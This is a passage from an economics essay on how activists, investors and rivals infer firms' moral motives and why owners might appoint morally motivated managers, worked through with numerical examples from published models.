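Since a stronger threat brings PrivacyPlus higher bids, it has a reason to fund Stryker's campaign. The first $10 it contributes raises both the harm and, in the model, the bids by $15. A second $10 adds only $7 to the bids, so PrivacyPlus wouldn't contribute it if it cared only about what it achieved itself. But the second $10 also gets $7 more from Stryker's target. If PrivacyPlus cares about what both activists achieve, it gains $14 from the second $10 and should contribute the full $20.

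The players gave less than this. About a third contributed nothing, half contributed $10, and 17 percent contributed $20. Those who said they wanted to maximize the two activists' combined achievements gave an average of $11.20, while those who cared only about their own gave $4.70. In the second group, 60 percent gave nothing, even though $10 would have paid for itself. They read in their instructions that a contribution would let Stryker spend more and do more harm, but they had to work out for themselves that it would also raise the bids. Professional activists have more time to notice this connection.

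Donors can strengthen the threat without any contact between the groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which distributes other people's donations among nonprofits, gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund. A company that dismisses a confrontational group because its budget is small may underestimate what the group's allies and donors would contribute to a promising campaign.

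### The conflict with the boycott data

Baron and colleagues say their results are consistent with King and McDonnell's study of boycotts and help explain it. It is hard to see how, because a good reputation made a boycott more likely in that study, whereas in the experiment the responsible-looking firm was more likely to win protection and the confrontational activist went easier on it.

The game leaves out some of the likely reasons for boycotting a respected company. Stryker gets no extra publicity for attacking Adcom, and a dollar of campaign spending does the same harm to either firm. Outside the game, some companies with good reputations have no cooperative activist to protect them.

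## Telling a firm's motive from its conduct

In the privacy experiment, players judged Adcom by its mission statement and its existing policy. A profit-maximizing firm could have written the same statement and adopted the same policy to please its customers. Activists, customers and employees face this difficulty when they try to work out why a firm is doing good. How much they can learn depends largely on whether anyone was pressuring the firm when it acted.

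Suppose 30 percent of firms are morally managed and adopt a safeguard with probability 0.9, whether or not activists threaten them. The rest are strategic and adopt it with probability 0.2 if left alone and 0.8 if threatened. Among 1,000 firms left alone, 270 morally managed firms and 140 strategic ones adopt the safeguard, so the probability that an adopter has a moral motive is 270/410, or about 66 percent. If activists threaten all 1,000 firms, the same 270 morally managed firms adopt it along with 560 strategic ones, and the probability falls to 270/830, or about 33 percent. That is barely higher than the 30 percent probability for a firm whose conduct hasn't been observed.

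This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence. If q is the probability that a strategic firm acts, then

P(moral, given that the firm acts) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7q)

The closer q gets to 0.9, the less an observer learns about a firm's motive, because strategic firms then behave more like morally managed ones. The last row of the table applies when outsiders can't tell which firms activists have threatened and assume that half of them were.

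| Circumstances | Probability of a moral motive if the firm acts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 66% | 5% |
| Threat | 33% | 18% |
| Unknown to the observer | 44% | 8% |

Observers can learn more by waiting to see what a firm does after the threat ends. Suppose a morally managed firm then keeps the safeguard with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.2. If a firm that gave in to the threat still keeps the safeguard, the probability that its motive is moral is 68 percent. But if strategic firms keep it with probability 0.7 because they have already paid for the equipment, that probability is only 38 percent.

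An activist can learn more about a manager's morals from a weak threat than from a strong one. In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs a firm $6 million a year, any profit maximizer would give in to an $8 million boycott, so the activist learns nothing about the manager if she gives in. But if she gives in to a boycott that would cost only $2 million, she must value the safeguard at $4 million or more, unless she has misjudged the threat.

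### What a good deed has to cost

A firm may also do good to look moral, even when nobody threatens it. *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning* (Falk and Tirole, 2016) models a person who is either moral or not. Both types care about their reputation, but only the moral type also values the good result itself. The following example adapts the model to a firm.

Suppose a moral manager values the result of some act at $6 million and a strategic manager values it at nothing. A firm earns $4 million more if everyone is sure it is moral than if everyone is sure it is strategic, and if people only partly believe it is moral, it earns a proportional share of that $4 million. As before, 30 percent of managers are moral.

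If the act costs more than $4 million, a strategic manager will not do it, because even a perfect reputation would not cover the cost. A moral manager will do it at a cost of up to $8.8 million, because she gains $6 million from the result and $2.8 million from raising the public's belief that she is moral from 30 percent to certainty. Between these two costs, only a moral manager acts, so the act proves that the manager is moral. Above $8.8 million, neither type acts, so observers learn nothing from a firm's failure to act.

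Falk and Tirole assume that the act is too expensive for strategic managers to imitate. If it costs less than $4 million, strategic managers have a reason to imitate moral ones. At a cost of $2 million, three in seven do. Seeing the act then raises observers' probability of a moral motive to 50 percent, which makes the reputation worth the $2 million it costs to imitate. If the act costs less than $1.2 million, every strategic manager imitates, and the probability stays at its initial 30 percent.

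A moral manager may also do nothing because she doubts that the safeguard would help. If it costs $6 million, she acts only if she thinks it has at least a 53 percent chance of working. A study that casts doubt on the safeguard therefore gives both moral and strategic managers an excuse. Falk and Tirole call such excuses narratives and note that they need only be minimally plausible. People who rely on a narrative want others to hear it because it protects their image, and those listeners can then use it too.

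A good reputation can also make a firm less willing to pay to show that it is moral. If the public already thinks a manager is 80 percent likely to be moral, acting adds only $0.8 million to the value of her reputation, and the most she will pay to act falls from $8.8 million to $6.8 million.

### How pressure takes away the credit

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who do good partly because they care about it, partly for a reward and partly for their image. Observers see only the act, which reflects the sum of these motives. When there is no reward and everyone cares equally about image, observers can work out exactly how much someone cares about doing good from how much she does. A reward makes this harder because people also differ in how much they want money.

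In the simplest version of the model, conscience and greed are unrelated. Suppose the reward for doing good is large enough that differences in greed affect conduct as much as differences in conscience do. If someone then does more good than expected, observers attribute half of the excess to conscience. If the reward doubles, they attribute only a fifth. The same reasoning applies to penalties.

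Profit-maximizing firms presumably differ less in greed than people do, but they differ in how much a boycott would hurt them. An outsider who doesn't know how vulnerable a firm is can't tell whether it gave in out of fear or conviction, much as not knowing how greedy people are makes their motives harder to infer.

A threat can therefore offset part of its own effect by reducing the reputation a firm gains from acting. In the Bayes example without a threat, the probability that a firm is moral is 66 percent if it acts and 5 percent if it doesn't. If a full moral reputation is worth $4 million, acting gains the firm about $2.4 million. Under threat, the probabilities are 33 and 18 percent, so acting gains it only about $0.6 million. The threat has to make up for the lost $1.8 million before it gives the firm any additional reason to act.

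For some people, the lost credit seems to outweigh the reward. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson with 238 potential blood donors. Without payment, 52 percent of women and 28 percent of men were willing to join a donor program. An offer of about $7 reduced the women's rate to 30 percent. The men's rate rose to 37 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. When participants could pass the money on to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53 percent. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women place more value on seeming caring, both to others and to themselves. It's unclear how far this applies to companies, since a boycott may hurt a large firm far more than losing credit would.

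### Pleasing customers and deterring activists

Customers may pay for signs of good character even if they don't care about the cause. *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace* compares eBay auctions with and without a donation to charity, matched by seller, title and starting price. It finds that charity items were 6 to 14 percentage points more likely to sell and attracted maximum bids 2 to 6 percent higher. The effects were largest for sellers without a long history on the site, which suggests that buyers took charity as a sign of a reliable seller. Employees can respond similarly. Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, mention firms that encourage community service partly to attract motivated staff.

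A firm facing activists may want the opposite reputation, one for toughness. In one version of their campaign model, Baron and Diermeier let firms send a message about whether they are hard or soft. Hard firms are less likely to be responsive to a campaign. They always send a hard message, while soft firms sometimes admit that they are soft and sometimes pose as hard.

Suppose half of all firms are hard, with a responsiveness of 0.2, and half are soft, with a responsiveness of 0.6. Before hearing from a firm, the activist puts the probability that it is responsive at 0.40. If half of the soft firms pose as hard, two thirds of hard messages come from hard firms, so a hard message lowers the activist's estimate to 0.33. A soft message raises the estimate to 0.60, because only soft firms send one.

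The table shows how the campaign changes with these estimates in the earlier example, where γ, α, β and η all equal 1 and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Message | Activist's estimate of responsiveness | Threatened harm | Demand (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Hard | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Soft | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Since a campaign costs the firm as much as the threatened harm either way, a soft firm that poses as hard saves $0.5 million. If posing were free, every soft firm would do it, and activists would ignore hard messages. But a firm that publicly defies an animal welfare group may lose customers and employees who care about animals. If posing costs $0.5 million, soft firms are indifferent between posing and admitting that they are soft, so exactly half of them could pose. If it costs less than about $0.42 million, they all pose.

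Activists also learn from how a firm responds to a campaign. Suppose a firm's responses to successive demands are independent once we know whether it is hard or soft. An activist who starts with a 0.40 estimate that the firm is soft should raise it to 0.50 if the firm concedes and lower it to 0.33 if the firm refuses. One refusal therefore strengthens a firm's reputation for toughness as much as a hard message does in the example. This gives firms a reason to refuse demands that would be cheap to meet.

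A firm that has made an improvement can benefit from denying that activists influenced it. Customers who believe the denial give the firm more credit, and activists who believe it have less reason to expect another concession. McDonald's denial that PETA influenced its changes in 2000 would have served both purposes, whether or not it was true. Because almost any firm would benefit from such a denial, outsiders can learn little from it without other evidence, such as records showing that the firm planned the change before the campaign began.

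### Comparing a firm with a profit maximizer

Checking whether firms that do more CSR earn less doesn't work well as a test of motive, as Bénabou and Tirole explain in their 2010 article. CSR that serves long-term profit or pleases customers and investors should go with higher profits, while CSR that reflects the wishes of managers and directors should go with lower ones. Most samples probably contain both, and the overall correlation is zero or slightly positive.

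Fioretti (2022), in *Caring or Pretending to Care?*, studied a single for-profit firm whose spending on good causes is measurable and visible to customers. According to an earlier version, Fioretti (2020), *Social Responsibility and Firm's Objectives*, the firm runs charity auctions of celebrities' belongings. Its donations affect both its revenues and its costs. Fioretti used the data to estimate a model of the business and found that the firm donated more than it would have, according to the model, if it cared only about profit.

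Suppose that donating another $10 from a $100 sale raises the winning bid by $3 and saves the firm $2 in obtaining the item. The firm loses $5 on the extra donation, so a profit maximizer wouldn't make it. If the firm makes it anyway, something other than profit must explain why it accepts the $5 loss.

In the earlier version, Fioretti reports that donations raised bidders' willingness to pay only modestly, so demand can't explain the firm's generosity. Fioretti also links the extra donations to a change in the firm's capital structure, and concludes that the firm's objectives include both profits and donations. In the published version, Fioretti calculates that a standard profit maximizer would need subsidies worth 58 percent of the firm's spending on good causes to behave the same way. If the subsidy were a flat rate, this would correspond to a moral weight of 58 cents per dollar spent.

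This is unusually direct evidence that a firm gave up profit, but any benefit the model omits would look like generosity. For example, donations might bring press coverage that attracts celebrities years later. A company whose whole business is charity auctions may also have attracted founders and investors who care more about charity than most.

### Buying standing with the owners' money

Even a firm that clearly gives up profit may not be acting out of conscience, because its managers may enjoy the gratitude, invitations and prestige that come with CSR while the shareholders pay for it. Bénabou and Tirole note that companies often give to charities whose boards include their own executives or directors.

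*Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2013) tests whether managers spend more on CSR than shareholders would want. If they do, they should cut back when more of the cost falls on them. In 2003 the United States lowered its top tax rate on dividends from 35 to 15 percent, so managers who owned shares gave up more after-tax income when their firms spent money on CSR instead of paying it out. A manager who owned 0.1 percent of a firm now kept 85 cents of every $1,000 in dividends instead of 65 cents, which would hardly change her behavior. A manager who owned 5 percent kept $42.50 instead of $32.50. Managers with very large stakes had little reason to overspend on CSR in the first place. Cheng and colleagues therefore predicted that firms whose managers had medium stakes would cut back the most.

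They divided firms into three groups by executives' shareholdings in 2001 and 2002 and followed their KLD ratings, the measure of CSR that Baron, Harjoto and Jo also used. By the end of 2004, ratings in the medium group had fallen by 0.14 standard deviations more than in the low group and 0.22 more than in the high group. The difference from the low group was only weakly significant and shrank to 0.10 by the end of 2006, while the difference from the high group grew to 0.29.

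Cheng and colleagues also looked at close votes on shareholders' proposals to improve corporate governance. Whether a proposal gets 49 or 51 percent of the vote is largely a matter of luck, so firms where it narrowly passes should otherwise be similar to firms where it narrowly fails. In the year of the vote, CSR ratings grew more slowly where the proposal narrowly passed than where it narrowly failed, by about a third of a standard deviation. In the published version, Cheng and colleagues (2023) add that firms with medium stakes also gained more in market value after the tax cut, as one would expect if their CSR had been costing shareholders money.

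These results concern the last dollar spent on CSR, so a firm's other CSR may well be profitable. KLD ratings also measure more than charitable giving, but *Private Benefits of Corporate Philanthropy and Distortions to Corporate Financing and Investment* examines donations directly. It finds that donations fell after the 2003 tax cut and after hedge funds challenged a firm's management, while investment rose.

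Neither test can distinguish a manager with a conscience from one who wants praise. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the manager gets a private benefit from CSR, which they say could come from altruism as well as from perks. Both kinds of manager would cut back on CSR when it costs them more. Only the manager with a conscience is morally motivated in the sense used here, because the other values what people think of the conduct rather than the conduct itself.

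Owners can also want public approval. In *Selfish Shareholders*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2021) studied corporate donations at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many firms were short of money. Most shareholders opposed the donations. Large individual shareholders favored them, and Fioretti and colleagues attribute this to the shareholders' concern for their own image, since the public tends to identify them with their firms. Institutional shareholders got no such benefit and preferred to make their own donations.

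One way to tell a moral motive from a concern for image is to look at conduct that few people see. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study of volunteer firefighters in Vermont by Carpenter and Myers, who measured altruism by how much each volunteer shared in an experimental game. More altruistic volunteers spent more time in training, which few people see, but they didn't answer emergency calls any more often. The pattern was reversed among volunteers with special license plates advertising their rescue work. A similar test for a firm might compare its conduct at a remote supplier with its conduct at its flagship store. Large, well-publicized gifts reveal much less about motive. Enron, for example, was a major donor in Houston before its collapse.

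### When the leaders change

A change of executives provides another test, because the firm's customers stay much the same. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, used language models to find 9,917 public stances that 836 large American companies took between 2008 and 2025 on issues such as climate change and abortion. When a registered Democrat joined a firm's top executives and increased the number of Democrats among them, the firm took an estimated 0.34 additional liberal stances that year, based on 65 such arrivals. The equivalent estimate for new board members was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out an effect.

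Customers' politics also mattered, at least on topics other than climate change. On those topics, a firm whose estimated share of Democratic customers was 10 percentage points higher took 0.22 more liberal stances a year. Pressure seemed to matter less. Only 11 percent of stances responded to criticism, and across 899 campaigns, firms took no more stances in the six months after being targeted. But a firm can concede to an activist without taking a public stance, so this doesn't show that the campaigns failed.

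About 73 percent of the stances described changes that a company had made or planned in its own operations. Most of the others expressed support for a cause without giving a business reason. These statements may be only weak evidence of conviction, because strategic firms can easily imitate acts that require little sacrifice. The average number of stances per firm rose to 2.0 in 2021 and fell to 0.7 by 2024. Managers' convictions probably didn't change that quickly, so many firms may have been following the public mood. But a sincere manager might also have spoken out less as the downsides of doing so grew.

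## Why owners appoint moral managers

An executive who acts on her convictions usually runs a company that other people own. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known objection to such conduct in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the firm's interests require is "spending someone else's money". The money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise and from employees if wages fall. In his view, she is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds without having been elected. He added that shareholders who want cleaner air can pay for it themselves.

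Friedman made exceptions for sole proprietors, who spend their own money when they give up profit, and for corporations set up to run a hospital or a school, whose founders want the manager to provide those services rather than make money. His objection therefore depends on what the owners agreed to. If shareholders knew about the CSR when they bought their shares and paid less for them as a result, it is hard to say that the manager took anything from them.

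### Who pays when investors see it coming

Baron (2007), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Social Entrepreneurship*, formalizes this reply. People can give to social causes themselves, and they can buy shares either in profit-maximizing firms or in firms that give away part of their profits. They get some satisfaction from a firm's giving, but perhaps less than from their own.

Suppose a founder has committed her company to giving away $20 million and is selling all its shares. The company would be worth $100 million if it maximized profit. Investors who would have donated that $20 million anyway, and are just as happy for the company to do it, will still pay $100 million. In Baron's terms, corporate giving is then a perfect substitute for personal giving. The test, which Bastianutti quotes, is whether an investor could get the same financial and social returns by combining shares in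 profit-maximizing firms with personal donations.

If investors value a dollar of the company's giving at only 60 cents, they will pay $92 million. The founder receives $8 million less than she could have, and the shareholders lose nothing, because they got what they paid for. But if she keeps her plans quiet, sells the shares for $100 million and the company then announces the donations, the shares fall to $92 million and the shareholders bear the loss. Baron concludes that Friedman's objection is really to surprises of this kind. (Anyone who invests in the AI developer Anthropic can know about its declared mission beforehand.)

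A founder might accept the $8 million loss for the warm glow of having created such a company. She might also want to give investors a combination of financial return and social good that they couldn't put together themselves. Baron adds that a founder like this takes even profitable CSR further than a profit maximizer would.

In *What is the Business of Business?*, Nilsson and Robinson (2017) also start from Friedman's point that investors can do their own giving, but they ask who can do good most cheaply. If a mine can keep waste out of a river for $1 million, and a charity would need $5 million to clean it up afterward, investors who care about the river should want the mine to act. On their account, CSR can survive competition even if it lowers profit, provided the firm has opportunities to do good that its investors lack. They attribute the spread of socially minded firms to new ways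 of doing business, because they argue that pure charity would have grown instead if people had merely come to care more about social causes.

The founder's discount exposes the company to takeover. A buyer who cares only about money could acquire it for a little over $92 million, cancel the donations and own a firm worth $100 million. Friedman similarly suggested that if the existing shareholders didn't fire a socially minded executive, whoever took over the company might. Shareholders who care about the cause have a reason not to sell. *Social takeovers* points out that those who accept a large premium give up their claim on the firm's profits but still have to live with any harm the new owner does. RSM's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR* suggests letting companies attacked by such funds call a cooling-off period.

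### Paying a manager to care

Owners who want CSR can pay a manager for it instead of finding one with moral convictions. The manager in the earlier example receives 1 percent of profit and would pay $10,000 of her own money for a unit of CSR. A manager with no such convictions makes the same choices if she receives the same share of profit and a bonus of $10,000 per unit. But she will care only about the kinds of CSR that her contract measures.

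Baron (2008), in *Managerial contracting and corporate social responsibility*, gives three reasons why shareholders might tie a manager's pay to social performance: customers may reward the firm for CSR, the manager may have social preferences, and the firm may have attracted shareholders who want CSR. The more customers reward CSR, the more strongly the best contract ties the manager's pay to both CSR and profit. When shareholders get more warm glow from CSR, they strengthen the incentive for social performance but leave the profit incentive unchanged.

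When customers reward CSR, the model also predicts that the relationship between CSR and profit changes with business conditions. In good times, firms with more able managers have higher operating profits and higher social spending, so the two are positively correlated. In bad times the correlation is negative, except among firms with very weak managers in very bad times, where it is zero. This is another reason to be wary of inferring motive from whether responsible firms earn more.

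Bebchuk and Tallarita find that more than half of S&P 500 companies use environmental, social or governance measures in executives' pay, though the weights are small, at about 1 to 12.5 percent. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2018) find that firms that adopt CSR-linked pay become more valuable, cut their emissions and produce more green innovations. They think these contracts direct managers' attention to people who matter to the firm's long-run finances but are easy to overlook. If so, even owners with no interest in the environment could want such a contract.

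### How a mild conscience can raise profit

Owners who care only about money may also have a reason to hire a manager who sincerely cares about something else. Economists developed the general idea, called strategic delegation, in the 1980s. For example, a manager who cares about sales will produce more than a profit maximizer would, and rivals who expect this may produce less, which can raise her firm's profit.

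*Moral management in competitive markets* (Martin, 2019) applies this to CSR. The model has two firms, whereas Baron's 2008 model has only one and therefore no rival that can react to the choice of manager. The owners each choose a manager, the managers choose how much CSR to do, and then the firms set prices. Everyone can see what happened at the previous stage. The model first appeared in Martin's thesis, and the calculations here follow that version.

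Customers have different tastes, spread evenly along a line of length one with a firm at each end, and each buys one product. They prefer the nearer firm but will switch for a lower price or more CSR. In the simplest case, each unit of CSR adds 1 to what every customer will pay, v(s) = s, and s units cost the firm F(s) = s²/2 however much it sells. Firm A then charges

price = 1 + (s_A − s_B)/3

and earns

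profit = ½[1 + (s_A − s_B)/3]² − s_A²/2

Firm B's formulas are the same with the letters swapped. A manager increases her firm's CSR until the last bit costs as much as it brings in, counting both revenue and her moral weight. For firm A, this gives

s_A = (3 − s_B + 9μ_A)/8

If B's manager does one more unit of CSR out of conviction, A cuts the CSR it does for profit by an eighth of a unit. B's extra CSR draws customers away from A and forces A to lower its price. With fewer customers, A earns less from improving its product, so some of its CSR is no longer profitable.

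The table compares outcomes under different managers. In the middle row, A's owner appoints a moral manager with a μ of 0.042, the most profitable choice when B's manager is a profit maximizer. In the last row, both owners appoint managers with a μ of 1/24, each the best choice given the other's.

| Managers | A's CSR | B's CSR | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two profit maximizers | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.4444 | 0.4444 |
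| A's is mildly moral, B's is not | 0.382 | 0.327 | 0.4455 | 0.4284 |
| Both are mildly moral | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.4297 | 0.4297 |

A's moral manager does about 0.048 more units of CSR than a profit maximizer did. If B did not change its CSR, this would reduce A's profit by 0.0010. But B cuts its CSR by 0.006 units, which adds 0.0021 to A's profit, for a net gain of about 0.0010.

The manager's convictions have to be mild, because the cost of extra CSR soon grows faster than the benefit to A of B cutting back. If μ is above about 0.085, A earns less than it would under a profit maximizer. Even the best μ raises A's profit by only about 0.2 percent, while B's falls by 3.6 percent.

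B's owner has the same incentive, and when both owners appoint moral managers, each earns about 3 percent less than with two profit maximizers. Neither owner can gain by switching back to a profit maximizer alone. If B's owner did so while A kept its moral manager, B would earn 0.4287 instead of 0.4297. Both owners would prefer an agreement to hire only profit maximizers, but each would then want to break it.

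Appointing moral managers increases CSR, though in the example firms still do less than the socially best amount, which is 0.5 units each. Martin measures the social value of CSR as its public benefit minus its cost, and assumes that the benefit equals what customers will pay for it. Whether firms do too little or too much depends on how strongly one firm's CSR crowds out the other's. If CSR cost slightly less than a third of what it does in the example, the crowding out would be strong enough for owners to appoint managers who did too much. According to the published article, this happens when competition is intense enough.

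A monopolist's owner has no such reason to hire a moral manager. There is no rival to retreat, so any CSR beyond the profit-maximizing level reduces profit. Martin notes that the owner might still hire a moral manager who would work for a smaller share of the profits.

### Sincere managers with strategic owners

A's manager in the middle row is morally motivated. Given what B is doing, she does more CSR than would maximize profit, and she does it because she values it. But her owner's reason for appointing her was profit. The firm therefore has a moral manager and a strategic owner, so it's a mistake to assume that every firm is either sincere or calculating.

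This makes it harder to detect a firm's motive by comparing the firm with a profit maximizer. A's owners gain from appointing a moral manager, because without her B would do more CSR and A would earn less. But an economist who took B's conduct as given would find that she gives up profit, and might wrongly conclude that the owners were generous. The manager herself is sincere, so her CSR isn't the "window dressing" that Friedman thought much talk of social responsibility was.

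Martin's model contains no activists. An activist who presses firm A deals with its manager, and a manager who gives weight to moral concerns is easier to pressure, whatever the owner's reason for appointing her. The gain from appointing her is only 0.2 percent, which a single campaign could wipe out, so an owner who expects campaigns may do better with a profit maximizer.

### Why a profit maximizer can't do the same

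A's owner gains nothing by keeping the profit maximizer and telling her to act like a moral manager, because B would not believe her. Suppose she announces that A will do 0.382 units of CSR, and B believes her and cuts back to 0.327. Her most profitable choice is now 0.334 units, which earns 0.4465, more than the 0.4455 she would get by keeping her word. B can work this out, so it ignores the announcement, and both firms go back to 0.333. B can believe a moral manager because she actually wants to do 0.382 units.

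A profit maximizer does worse here because of the timing. If A could install its equipment first, where B could see it, a profit maximizer would choose 0.382 units herself. In this example, hiring a moral manager is therefore worth exactly as much to A's owner as being able to move first.

Martin also considers an established firm facing a rival that has not yet entered the market. The more CSR the established firm does, the fewer customers are left for a newcomer, so the established firm's owners gain by appointing a manager who is moral enough to make entry unattractive. A newcomer with a moral manager is harder to keep out, because that manager values the good she would do as well as the profit.

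### If owners can change their minds

Everything so far assumes that the moral manager stays in charge until she has made her decision, but her owner may prefer to replace her sooner. Once B has settled on 0.327 units, and before A has spent anything, replacing her with a profit maximizer would raise A's profit from 0.4455 to 0.4465. If B expects this, it will not cut back, so hiring her achieves nothing.

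This danger exists only after B has decided and before A has paid for its CSR. If A's owner openly replaces the manager before B decides, B goes back to 0.333 units and A earns 0.4444, so the owner has no reason to replace her. Replacing her after A has paid for its CSR gains nothing, because the money is already spent and a manager's morals don't affect prices in this model.

An owner could also undo the appointment without dismissing the manager. A manager's moral weight, μ, falls as her share of profit rises, so secretly quadrupling that share would cut her μ to a quarter. In *Strategic Corporate Purpose*, Albuquerque and Cabral (2023) raise this problem with earlier work on strategic delegation, because secret changes to a manager's contract undermine any commitment it was meant to create.

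This makes job security for moral managers more attractive to owners, because rivals are more likely to take a manager seriously if her owner can't easily dismiss her. The owner gives up some later control to gain more influence over the rival. Martin mentions that such managers can become entrenched even when shareholders object, which people usually regard as a failure of corporate governance.

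### Committing to a mission statement

In Albuquerque and Cabral's own model, owners choose a mission statement instead of a manager. The owners care only about money, but the statement commits the firm to put a certain weight on a good cause, alongside profit, in its later decisions. That weight is either zero or one fixed amount, and each of the two firms knows the other's choice.

The two firms then choose between an old, dirty technology and a clean one that is cheap only if both adopt it. Electric cars are a possible example, because a carmaker that switches alone can't count on a good network of charging stations. The following figures scale up an example from Albuquerque and Cabral. Each firm earns $4 million if both keep the old technology and $6 million if both adopt the clean one. If only one adopts it, that firm earns nothing because its costs are so high, and the other takes the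 whole market and earns $9 million.

Two profit maximizers will keep the old technology, since each earns more that way whatever the other does. This changes if both have mission statements that make adopting the clean technology worth $3.5 million to them on top of profit. If the other firm adopts it, adopting is worth 6 + 3.5 = $9.5 million, more than the $9 million from keeping the old technology. If the other firm doesn't, adopting is worth only $3.5 million, less than the $4 million from keeping the old technology. Each firm therefore prefers to match the other, and both can end up adopting the clean technology and earning $6 million each.

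A mission statement has no effect if only one firm has one, because the other firm keeps the old technology and the first then does too. But a firm that adopts a mission statement first gives its rival a reason to adopt one, which Albuquerque and Cabral call strategic leadership. Even when both firms have mission statements, each might keep the old technology because it expects the other to, though Albuquerque and Cabral think it more plausible that both will switch.

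Similar results hold for wages in an industry that customers judge by its worst employer. In a supply chain, a mission statement can be profitable for one firm even if the other doesn't have one. Production stops if either the supplier or the manufacturer shuts down, so when one buys a backup generator, the other has more reason to buy one too. As long as the weight on the mission isn't too large, each firm does better with a mission statement whatever the other chooses, and neither has to move first.

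The two theories differ most in how one firm's good conduct affects the other. In Martin's duopoly, B's CSR takes customers from A, so A gains by making B do less of it. In Albuquerque and Cabral's examples, B's good conduct helps A, so A gains by encouraging it. Owners who both commit to a mission in these examples can therefore end up richer than two profit maximizers, whereas Martin's owners end up poorer. Any sufficiently small moral weight raises profit in Martin's model, but in the technology example a weight below $3 million would change nothing, because each firm would still keep the old technology.

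Owners who appoint a moral manager need the other firm to react in a way that helps them, whether by doing less CSR or more. Martin suggests that owners would want profit maximizers if one firm's CSR encouraged the other's, for example because their products were complements. That is right if the rival's CSR still hurts the firm, but firms with complementary products usually benefit from each other's improvements. In the supply chain example, the firms benefit in this way and owners do choose a mission.

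Both theories also work only if the other firm believes the commitment. Albuquerque and Cabral rely mainly on reputation. Their example is General Motors, which declared in 2021 that it would sell only zero-emission vehicles by 2035. They expect its reputation to suffer badly if it doesn't. They also mention hiring a chief executive known for CSR, tying the chief executive's pay to CSR, and registering as a B-corporation, a company with aims besides profit. They acknowledge evidence that a joint commitment by the heads of major American companies had little effect, but argue that a single firm's specific promise is harder to abandon than a vague collective one.

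Courts may do little to hold managers to a mission statement, because the business judgment rule, which protects managers who sacrifice profit, gives them similar latitude to neglect the statement. Albuquerque and Cabral propose that shareholders vote on mission statements to give the statements more force.

A shareholder who cares about the cause and one who cares only about money may both vote for the same statement. Albuquerque and Cabral say that no one could tell the two shareholders apart by their behavior, which is true within their model. But the two would choose differently if firm B went out of business. A strategic owner of firm A would then want a profit maximizer in charge, while an owner who shared the manager's convictions would have a reason to keep her.

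## Whether competition wears moral conduct down

A moral manager whose owners support her still has to compete with firms that may not share her convictions. Managers in this position often argue, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A farmer may claim that if farms at home gave up cages, shoppers would buy cheaper and less humane meat from abroad. Arms makers use the same argument to justify selling to dictators, and doctors use it to justify prescribing opioids to patients who want them.

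Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, break this replacement argument into three premises: suppliers have moral concerns but would lose customers by acting on them, suppliers care about outcomes, and buyers benefit from the bad conduct, as a corrupt official benefits from a bribe. They find that even in a model that allows for all three, the intensity of competition makes no difference to a profitable supplier's ethical choices.

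### How a lower price answers the argument

Suppose a clinic is considering stricter rules on painkillers. Its patients want the painkillers, so the rules make a visit worth $3 less to them. The manager would give up $4 a visit to have the rules. If she adopts them and cuts the fee by $3, patients are as satisfied as before and none leave. She gives up $3 a visit for something she values at $4, so she adopts the rules. If she valued them at only $2 a visit, she wouldn't adopt them. Her decision doesn't depend on how many other clinics there are in either case.

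The replacement argument assumes that the clinic will lose patients by being careful. If it keeps them by lowering its fee, no other clinic gets the chance to overprescribe to them. Lowering the price works when a firm is deciding how to serve a customer, but not when it is deciding whether to serve one. An arms maker that refuses to sell to a dictator can't keep him as a customer with a discount, so the argument still has some force in that case.

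Dewatripont and Tirole's proof generalizes the clinic example. Buyers respond to a net price, which is the price plus whatever the firm's conduct costs them. A firm can choose its net price to suit the competition, then choose its conduct separately, adjusting the actual price so that the net price stays put. Sales then stay put as well. Better conduct changes only what the firm earns and what good it does on each unit sold, and the manager stops improving when

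α × extra good per unit = extra cost per unit − extra amount buyers will pay per unit

Here α is the moral weight the manager places on the good done. In the clinic, the last term is negative because patients dislike the rules. The number of units sold multiplies every term, so it cancels out, and the condition does not depend on the firm's rivals.

Counting lost customers gives the same result. Suppose an improvement makes a product 10 cents less attractive and the firm leaves its price alone. A firm that earns $10 on each sale might lose 1 percent of its customers. In a more competitive market, where firms earn only $1 a sale, it would lose 10 percent. Either way, the firm loses about 10 cents for each customer it started with. The larger loss of customers and the smaller margin cancel out because firms set their margins according to how readily customers leave.

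### What the proof assumes

The units sold cancel out only if the manager's concern is proportional to them, so that she minds 2 tons of carbon twice as much as 1 ton. Dewatripont and Tirole call this consequentialism. It covers managers who care about the whole industry's emissions and those who care only about their own firm's.

A manager who cares about the act itself behaves differently. Suppose she would give up to $100,000 a year to do the right thing, however much she sells, and doing it costs $1 a unit. She does it only if she sells fewer than 100,000 units. Competition that makes firms larger therefore worsens her conduct, while new entrants that leave each firm with fewer customers improve it. A manager who follows Kant and acts as if every supplier would copy her behaves well however intense the competition is. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, likewise finds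 that the type of ethical dilemma matters. Markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the dilemma draws an emotional response, or if firms respond to new entrants by serving niches.

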